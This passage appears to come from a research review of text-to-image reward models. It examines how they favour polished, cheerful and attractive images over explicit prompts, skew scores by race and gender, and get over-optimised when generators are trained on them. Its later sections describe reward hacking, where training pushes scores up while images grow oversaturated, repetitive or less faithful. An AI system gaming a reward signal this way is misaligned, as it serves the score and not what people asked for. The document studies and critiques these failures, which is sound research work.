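
In a more controlled test of emotion, Guo and colleagues generated pictures expressing happiness and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to change nothing else. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPS v2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

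Raters may well prefer cheerful pictures when the prompt doesn't mention a mood, but it would be surprising if most of them chose a smiling face for a prompt about an angry one. HPSv3 has probably generalized the raters' preference for cheerful pictures to prompts where they don't have it.

### Real photographs and paintings

Generated images that are meant to look bad often still look polished, so Guo and colleagues also used real photographs. They searched the AVA collection of contest entries for pictures with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, and kept 2,928. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption describing the content and style and another describing only the content. A generator made a clean image from the content-only caption. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean image against the caption that included the style, which only the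 photograph fully matches.

HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs imitating damaged or aged film, and about 8 points each for deliberate blur and extreme exposure. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.9-point gap means a 99.7% predicted probability that a person would prefer the clean image.

The photograph and the generated image in this test differ in composition, resolution and every detail the caption left out, so blur and grain can't explain the whole gap. Nobody was asked which image they preferred, but AVA's votes could help. If HPSv3 gives low scores to blurred photographs that the voters rated highly, its scores depart from their preferences as well as from the prompt.

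Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings with HPSv3. The average was 5.86, which would rank tenth among the 12 entries on its leaderboard of generators, and Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. They take this as a sign that HPSv3 penalises art outside mainstream taste. The comparison is weak because scores for images with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

### Is a preference for polish a fault?

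Most people who use an image generator probably want an attractive picture, and few ask for a blurred or ugly one. A developer can reasonably choose a default that pleases most users. On this view, a score of average preference works as intended when it rewards polish, and the only fault is presenting it as a measure of general quality. Its developers should say whose preferences were averaged and what instructions the annotators received.

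Guo and colleagues agree that the models do what their developers claim, and that the bias reflects the goal rather than a technical failure. But they object to a general preference overriding an explicit request. They also point out that generators such as Nano Banana can make both polished and deliberately unpolished images, so following unusual prompts doesn't have to make ordinary images worse.

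Scoring images by the majority's taste is most justified when the prompt leaves the style open. It is much less justified when the prompt specifies blur, because the relevant preferences are then those of people who want a blurred picture. HPSv3 takes the prompt as an input, so users can reasonably expect its score to reflect such a request.

Two experiments would help settle the dispute. In the first, annotators with HPDv3's instructions would judge the pairs that Guo and colleagues used. If they chose the polished images, HPSv3 would be reproducing their preferences, and the remedy would be to change the instructions. If they chose the images that followed the prompt, HPSv3 would be mispredicting even its own raters' preferences.

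In the second, people who had written such prompts for their own work would choose between the two images without knowing how either was made. If they usually chose the polished image, the defence of average preference would hold even for explicit requests. If they usually chose the image they had asked for, the score would be a poor guide for those prompts, however rare. Records of real prompts would then show how many users this affects.

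## Do the scores favour some people's appearance over others'?

Reward models also score pictures differently depending on who is in them. When researchers optimise images for higher scores, women often end up showing more skin, and many Black, Asian and Latino people end up looking White. Several reward models favour attractive faces, as human raters do. It is less clear how much of this is a response to the people in the pictures and how much comes from how researchers made the test images.

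### Pushing images towards a higher score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusted the starting noise of three fast generators to raise each image's score, without changing the generators themselves. Each of 100 steps moves the noise in the direction that raises the score fastest:

new ε = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)],

where ε is the noise, G(ε, p) is the image that the generator makes from it for prompt p, R is the reward and λ is the reward's weight. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and η sets the size of the step.

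To measure sexualisation, the researchers wrote 504 prompts for full-body photos of people doing ordinary things, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. The prompts combine two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 activities, though shorter versions leave some of these out. A classifier rated the sexual content of each image as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers flagged everything above neutral.

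PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, but the researchers also measured how much of each visible person was bare skin. With PickScore, the proportion of bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested whether optimisation changes the race or gender of the person in an image when the prompt mentions neither. The generators rarely produce varied people from a prompt such as "photo of a doctor", so they searched for noise that would produce them. For each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, such as a Black female doctor, they used CLIP to steer the image towards three reference pictures. They then optimised that noise for each reward model. They classified the person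 before and after this optimisation by using CLIP to find which group of portraits in a database of real people the image most resembled.

With HPS v2, 89.2% of the people who did not look White at the start looked White at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who looked White at the start almost always still did at the end. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of women into men.

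The researchers had to search for noise that produced a Black female doctor, so almost any further change to these starting images might bring back the person the generator usually draws. In a control experiment that lowered the scores instead of raising them, people who had not looked White mostly stayed that way, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The differences between reward models are harder to interpret, because λ ranged from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS v2. This partly offsets the scores' different scales, but CLIP may still have had a weaker effect on the images. The researchers also used CLIP to help create the starting images and to classify the results, so its errors about race could affect both.

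### Scoring matched pictures of different people

The same team also scored existing pictures without optimising them. They used three sets of generated images in which race and gender vary while most other details stay similar, and paired them with prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person" or "a photo of a nurse". For each prompt, they fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error.

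Here β₂ is the gap between women's and men's scores, and β₃ shows whether that gap differs by race.

HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. PickScore's differences were smaller. These rankings show a consistent order, but they don't measure the gaps between scores, which could be tiny.

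Gender affected scores most when the prompt named a job. In one set of faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women hold. The only exceptions favoured men, whose faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women. The pattern was weaker in a set of pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave more evidence of the person's job.

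### Do people rate attractive faces as better images?

For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, researchers at the University of Southampton asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the images were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. All participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

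The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated images would not affect the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, for both fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028).

The result for fidelity is more surprising, because a person's looks should not affect how realistic a photograph is. However, celebrity photographs also differ in lighting, pose and retouching, and a better photograph can make someone look more attractive. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so a high ranking could have influenced the rating.

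### Which reward models share this preference?

The Southampton team then scored the 16,000 edited faces described earlier, using the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows which edit correlated most strongly with each score.

| Scorer | Strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
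| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Between −0.31 and 0.31 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Between −0.27 and 0.27 |

The team included CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls that had not learned from human preferences, but only CLIP fits that description. The LAION predictor learned from people's ratings of photographs and AI art. Its weaker correlation suggests that training on human taste doesn't always make a model strongly favour attractive faces.

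Editing a face to look more attractive may also make it younger, smoother or better lit, so the team checked HPSv3 on two collections of unedited photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in both, so attractiveness could account for about 12% of the variation in scores. For the four most affected reward models, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 in images that five generators made from descriptions of faces. The effect therefore seems to be much weaker in ordinary use than in the editing test.

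Optimising images for a higher score can amplify a bias in the reward model. Researchers asked three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise to raise the HPS v2.1 score. The average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite gender pattern, but they used a different reward model, ImageReward, and prompts about jobs.

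To reduce the bias, the team adjusted each score S using a predictor of facial attractiveness, A:

adjusted S = S + β₀ · A + β₁.

They chose β₀ and β₁ to make the scores depend less on attractiveness while changing them as little as possible. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't test whether the adjusted scores predict people's choices as well as the original scores do, and the correction carries over any bias in the attractiveness predictor.

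### Could attractive faces change a leaderboard?

The Southampton team also used the participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard, treating the real photographs and the generated faces as two competing generators. They chose less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) and more attractive generated ones (67.9). Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished with an average Elo rating of 1562 and the real ones with 1438. That 124-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of votes.

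When the team instead chose more attractive real faces, the real photographs led by only 12 points. But the difference in attractiveness was also smaller, at 9.8 points instead of 33.8.

The team describes these as constructed scenarios, and they don't measure the distortion on any existing leaderboard. Real users ask for many things besides portraits. If two generators were otherwise equal and one had this advantage in 10% of votes, it would win about 51.7% of all votes, a lead of about 12 rating points, which could still change the order of closely ranked generators.

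### Skin tone or damage from editing?

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the skin lightness in 210 real photographs of faces and 54 generated pictures of people, making the skin up to 15 units lighter or darker on a standard lightness scale. Four scorers rated each version with the neutral prompt "a photo".

A scorer that favours light skin should give higher scores as the skin gets lighter, while one that penalises editing should score the original highest and give lower scores as the skin is made lighter or darker. On the real photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore mostly behaved as if they penalised editing. Changing the lightness of the background instead of the skin lowered their scores similarly, which suggests that they were responding to the edit itself.

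Xu also took each scorer's top-rated image from sets of four and compared the skin tones with those of images picked at random. The table gives the difference in degrees on a scale used in dermatology, where a difference of 26° is about one step between the six standard skin types.

| Scorer | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 26.1° darker | 0.2° lighter (not significant) |
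| HPS v2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| ImageReward | 0.2° darker (not significant) | 1.3° darker (not significant) |

In tests on generated faces alone, the LAION predictor appears to strongly favour dark skin. Xu attributes this to differences in how the generator draws people with different skin tones. That explanation is incomplete, because the edits start from the same image, so those differences should largely cancel out. Findings from these generated faces don't carry over to photographs, and the results don't establish why.

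"Fidelity preference" is also too broad a term for what Xu found. Only the LAION predictor penalised all four kinds of edit (changes to skin lightness, background lightness, hue and sharpness). PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred faces. Blurring smooths skin, so this may be related to PickScore's higher scores for attractive faces.

Xu's conclusion is weakest for HPS v2, whose scores are on a different scale from the LAION predictor's and PickScore's. Xu calls HPS v2's response to the skin edits negligible because its changes in score are about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's. HPS v2's raw score is a cosine similarity of about 0.3, while PickScore multiplies its cosine similarity by about 100. If Xu used the raw scores, as seems likely from the numbers, HPS v2's response has to be multiplied by about 100 for a fair comparison with PickScore's.

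| Scorer, real photographs | Average penalty for editing | Preference for lighter over darker edits |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.088 | −0.008 |
| HPS v2, as reported | −0.0008 | 0.0022 |
| HPS v2, multiplied by 100 | −0.08 | 0.22 |

On this scale, HPS v2's scores depend more on whether an edit lightens or darkens the skin than on the editing itself. The choices in the best-of-four test, which don't depend on the scale, also favoured lighter skin. The preference varied by group, with HPS v2 favouring lighter edits of White and Middle Eastern faces but darker edits of Black faces. Each group had only 30 photographs, so this needs a larger test.

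### Which findings does this undercut?

Xu's results weaken claims about skin-tone preferences that rest only on generated faces. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three sets of matched pictures, all of them generated. If generators draw White people more convincingly, HPS v2 and ImageReward could rank those pictures highest because they are better images. Pictures of White people ranked highest for both flattering and unflattering prompts, which fits this explanation.

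Image quality can't as easily explain differences that depend on the prompt. In the set of plain faces, a man's picture is equally sharp whether the prompt contains "nurse" or "pilot", so quality alone wouldn't make the gender gap follow employment statistics. It also wouldn't make VQAScore reverse its ranking of Black and White people when the prompt becomes negative.

Optimising for HPS v2 scores moved images towards White people, and optimising for PickScore made images of women more sexualised, whatever the cause. Xu didn't test either effect and says the skin-tone results neither confirm nor refute the findings about racial groups. Lightening skin leaves hair and facial features unchanged, so it doesn't reproduce a change in perceived race.

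Editing damage also can't easily explain the preference for attractive faces. If edits that made faces more attractive and edits that made them less attractive damaged the images equally, both would lower the scores and the correlation would be about zero. Damage could produce the observed correlations only if the edits that made faces less attractive did more harm. Editing can't have caused the correlation of 0.35 in unedited photographs.

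### Where could the preferences come from?

Raters are a likely source of the preference for attractive faces, since people in the ranking study also showed it. ImageReward shows it less than the other preference models. Its annotators had to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, while Pick-a-Pic users only had to click the image they preferred. These instructions may not explain ImageReward's weaker preference, though, because the model also started from BLIP instead of CLIP.

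PickScore's sexualised results could come from Pick-a-Pic's contents. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledged that some sexual content might remain despite their filters and could bias the data. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), an earlier audit led by Abdel Magid, examined ten random samples of 1,000 images from the training set and found prompts for sexually explicit material, violence and child nudity. Researchers still train generators on a later version of the dataset. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) used it for comparison with earlier methods, but took the prompts for its user study from HPD v2 to protect participants.

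Training a generator directly on people's choices in Pick-a-Pic seems to increase the share of flagged images much less than optimising images for PickScore does. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports that such training raised the share from 4.4% to 5.4% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, and from 1.0% to 1.3% on the safer HPD v2 prompts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 19-point rise under PickScore, because the classifiers, prompts and methods all differ.

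Sexual prompts alone wouldn't lead PickScore to score bare skin higher, since both images in a comparison come from the same prompt. Users would also have to choose the more revealing image more often. Researchers could check whether they do by running a nudity classifier on the winning and losing images.

CLIP's pretraining is a plausible source of the link between gender and jobs. If web images of pilots mostly show men, CLIP can learn to associate pilots with men without any rater preferring male pilots. CLIP also made some people in the images look more White, without any preference training. But the starting model can't explain why PickScore sexualised images most while HPS v2 had the strongest effect on race, because both started from the same version of CLIP.

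Retraining PickScore on altered versions of Pick-a-Pic would help separate these sources. The original training took less than an hour, so each retraining would be fairly quick.

| Training data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None (CLIP-H as released) | How much bias was there before preference training |
| All of Pick-a-Pic | How much preference training adds |
| Pick-a-Pic without sexual prompts and images | How much of the addition depends on sexual content |
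| Pick-a-Pic without an equal number of random comparisons | Whether having less data explains the change |
| Pick-a-Pic, weighted so that the more attractive face wins half the time | How much depends on users' taste in faces |

Researchers would then use each version to optimise the same starting noise and to score the same real photographs. They would also need people to compare photographs matched for sharpness, lighting and pose. If those people did not prefer one racial group but a reward model scored that group higher, the raters' taste would be an unlikely source of the bias.

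## Do images get better when the score goes up?

Whether images get better as the score goes up depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for it. Picking the highest-scoring of several finished images is mild optimization, while training the generator to score higher is much stronger. The surest way to check is to ask people to compare images from before and after the optimization.

### Picking from finished images

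Kirstain and colleagues had several scorers choose from the same 100 images for each prompt, many of them generated by adding stock phrases to the prompt. Human raters preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons and to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%. PickScore's choice also beat a random image generated from the plain prompt about as often as it beat CLIP's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these results imply that CLIP's choice would do no better than the random image, and that the aesthetic predictor's would beat it only about 30% of the time. Selecting images with the wrong scorer can therefore give worse results than not selecting at all. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so it may have picked attractive images that had strayed from the request.

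Xu and colleagues report that ImageReward's top choice out of 64 images won 73.3% of comparisons with the baseline. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to pick the best image in each of several rounds and built the next round on it. In a study of 100 pairs, people preferred HPSv3's results to ImageReward's 87% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This shows that HPSv3 selects images better than ImageReward does, but it doesn't measure how much selection improved the images.

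In all three cases, the people who built the scorer also ran the test. They chose the prompts and the competing methods, so independent studies might find smaller gains.

Best-of-n selection also limits the damage a bad score can do, because it makes any particular image at most n times more likely to appear. If a generator produces some bizarre image once in a million attempts, best-of-100 selection will return it at most once in 10,000 runs, however high its score.

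### Why training finds images that nobody judged

Training has no such limit. Some methods pass gradients from the reward model into the generator. Others, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generate a group of images for each prompt and train the generator to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

If training fully maximised the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator, the probability of each image would become

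new p(x) = old p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the image's score, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a bizarre image starts out a million times less likely than an ordinary one but scores 1 point higher.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of the bizarre image relative to the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 in 1,000,000 |
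| 0.1 | 1 in 45 |
| 0.05 | 485 to 1 |

When a reward model gives a bizarre image a high score, annotators probably never saw anything like that image, because they judged what existing generators usually made. The score is a guess that no human choice has corrected, and training a generator to raise its score steers it toward images that the reward model overrates in this way.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that without any penalty, the optimal model makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, because moving probability from a lower-scoring image to a higher-scoring one always raises the average score. They conclude that reward hacking, a common name for over-optimisation, is inevitable with any reward model. But the proof only shows that variety disappears. With a perfect reward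 model, the one remaining image would be the one people liked most. The images get worse only if the reward model is wrong about the ones it ranks highest.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPS v2. After training on PickScore, SDXL drew an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn in almost the same pose and setting every time. CLIP similarity to the prompts fell below that of the original generators, and images looked more like cartoons even when the prompt asked for a photo. A penalty helped, but the best weight for it differed widely between the two models. SDXL produced good images with a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

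Jena and colleagues also used the original generator for the early denoising steps, which largely determine the layout, and the trained one for the later steps. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, this combination gave more varied and better images than the trained generator alone. The participants did not compare either version with the original generator, so the study can't show whether training had improved the images.

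### When the score rises and the images get worse

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore using Flow-GRPO, a form of GRPO for recent generators. People who compared the two models' images found the trained model's more attractive than the original's but lower in quality.

Mao and colleagues noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many good reference images. They treat it as a warning sign when a generator's images start to score higher on average than the references. They then retrain the reward model to tell the two apart, so the generator can't keep exploiting the same weakness.

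The effect of a reward may also depend on how good the generator already is. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro on HPS v2, and GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS v2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
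| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS v2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS v2 and a defect detector | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The smaller generator improved on every measure. The larger one produced more attractive but less realistic images, and adding a reward for images without visible defects more than reversed the loss of realism. Training with HPS v2 may help a weak generator avoid gross errors but do little for a stronger one except brighten its colours. This comparison covers only two generators and includes no human ratings.

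*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation partly to how GRPO uses the scores. For each image in a group, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. This result, the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that image. Because of the division, a tiny gap between scores can produce the same advantages as a large one.

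| Reward for three images | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Scores of 0.21, 0.28 and 0.35 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Scores of 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

If the scores in the second row came from HPS v2, they would imply only a 55% chance that a person prefers the highest-scoring image to the lowest-scoring one. Training would still change the model as much as if the difference were obvious. In the experiments, scores kept rising while training with HPS v2 made the images oversaturated and training with UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark.

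Wang and colleagues propose comparing every pair of images in a group and using each image's win rate as its reward. They report less over-optimisation, but the third row shows that win rates don't remove the amplification. A judge that always slightly preferred the more saturated image would produce the same push towards saturation. Win rates help more when the judge is inconsistent about near-ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have a win rate of 0.5 and training favours none of them.

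The reward model must have a consistent bias for the images to drift steadily in one direction, and amplification makes that bias worse. Amplification also can't explain the direction by itself, because random errors would push towards dark images as often as bright ones and mostly cancel out.

### Can other reward models catch the problem?

Developers can stop training before the images collapse, although *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early doesn't address the cause. They can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising, so many check the images with scorers they did not use in training.

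*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) is a typical case. Its method, DGPO, splits each group of images into those above and below the average score and trains the generator to favour the higher-scoring set. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way raised its PickScore from 21.72 to 23.89 on one set of prompts. Scores from four scorers not used in training also rose. The last column of the table shows how often each of these scorers scored the clean image higher in the defect test by Hong and colleagues.

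| Unused scorer | Starting network | Before training | After training | Preferred the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 5.39 | 6.08 | 42% |
| DeQA | Vision-language model | 4.07 | 4.40 | 51% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.87 | 1.32 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model | 3.33 | 3.74 | 65% |

These four checks are only partly independent of PickScore. The aesthetic predictor also relies on CLIP, so it may miss the same details. The other three scorers start from different networks. However, two of the four do no better than chance at detecting defects, and the other two miss many. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs. All four scores could still have risen if training had added distorted hands along with richer colours.

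Newer scorers can share training data as well as starting networks. HPSv3 was trained partly on Pick-a-Pic, which contains the user choices that PickScore learned from, so the two may share some biases.

Two experiments suggest that a generator can improve on several scores not used in its training while people see image quality decline. The DGPO paper tested Flow-GRPO with PickScore as the reward, and all four scores not used in training rose too, including DeQA's rating of image quality. But when Mao and colleagues used the same method and reward, people thought image quality had fallen. The two experiments used different versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and may have trained for different lengths of time, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

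A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If CLIP similarity falls during training on PickScore, as it did for Jena and colleagues, developers have good reason to look at whether the images have lost content.

### Training on votes from Arena

Ban and colleagues tested whether a much larger reward model, trained on Arena votes, would be more robust. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. During training, they randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted the hue slightly and added faint noise. Such small changes rarely affect which image a person prefers, so the model should learn not to depend on them. They did not train a version without these changes, so it is unknown whether the changes helped.

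Training FLUX.2-dev on a reward based only on the votes made the images more decorated, but they increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for. The team then added two kinds of checklist, which a vision-language model answers for each image. One covers whether everything in the prompt is present, with about 18 questions per prompt. The other checks for anything unwanted, and applies only to the roughly 31% of prompts that seem to call for strict adherence.

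The team examined 205 cases in which the resulting generator still did badly and found two recurring faults. It added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless writing on a napkin, and it produced photorealistic images when asked for illustrations. For example, a request for the storybook style of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photo.

To discourage these faults, they added vetoes on the preference reward:

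adjusted reward = z − v · max(z, 0),

where z is the normalised preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An image with z = 1.5 and garbled text gets 0, while one with z = −0.8 stays at −0.8. Avoiding a fault earns nothing extra. When the team rewarded images for passing the detectors instead, the win rate against the original generator, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for vetoes.

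| Training reward for FLUX.2-dev | Win rate judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate judged by GPT-5.4 | Arena rating from human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | – | 1133 |
| Arena votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% | not tested |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% | not tested |
| Arena votes and both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% | 1190 |
| The same with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% | not tested |
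| Average of the previous two generators' parameters | 66.0% | 57.2% | 1202 |

Training with the checklists clearly improved the generator in human votes. Its gain of 57 points means it should win about 58% of votes against the original. Averaging in the version with vetoes added another 12 points, which is within the margin of error of about 13. The vetoes seemed to reduce garbled text, since clean text accounted for 9% of wins with vetoes and 3% without.

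People never judged the generator trained on votes alone, so only AI judges' ratings support the claim that the checklists were necessary. Those judges also saw the best of five saved versions, which inflates every result. In the human test, visitors to Arena rated the generator, but the researchers work for the company that runs Arena, and the reward model had also learned from Arena visitors. The generator's success in that test may not carry over to people with different tastes or prompts.

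The restraints may have mattered more than a better reward model. With PickScore in place of the Arena model, the final recipe won 62.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62.3% of those judged by GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 win rate was higher than that of the version trained on Arena votes, even though PickScore is a much older and smaller reward model.

### How much pressure can the scores withstand?

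Human tests support using current preference scores to choose among up to about 100 images from an unchanged generator. They also support limited training on these scores when other rewards keep the images faithful to the prompt, but the evidence covers only FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 Arena points. No human test shows that a developer can safely keep training on a single preference score for as long as it rises.

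No one knows exactly when during training the images stop improving. To find out, researchers could save a generator at regular intervals during training and have people compare each version with the original. Ban and colleagues made this comparison at five points, but used AI models as the judges.
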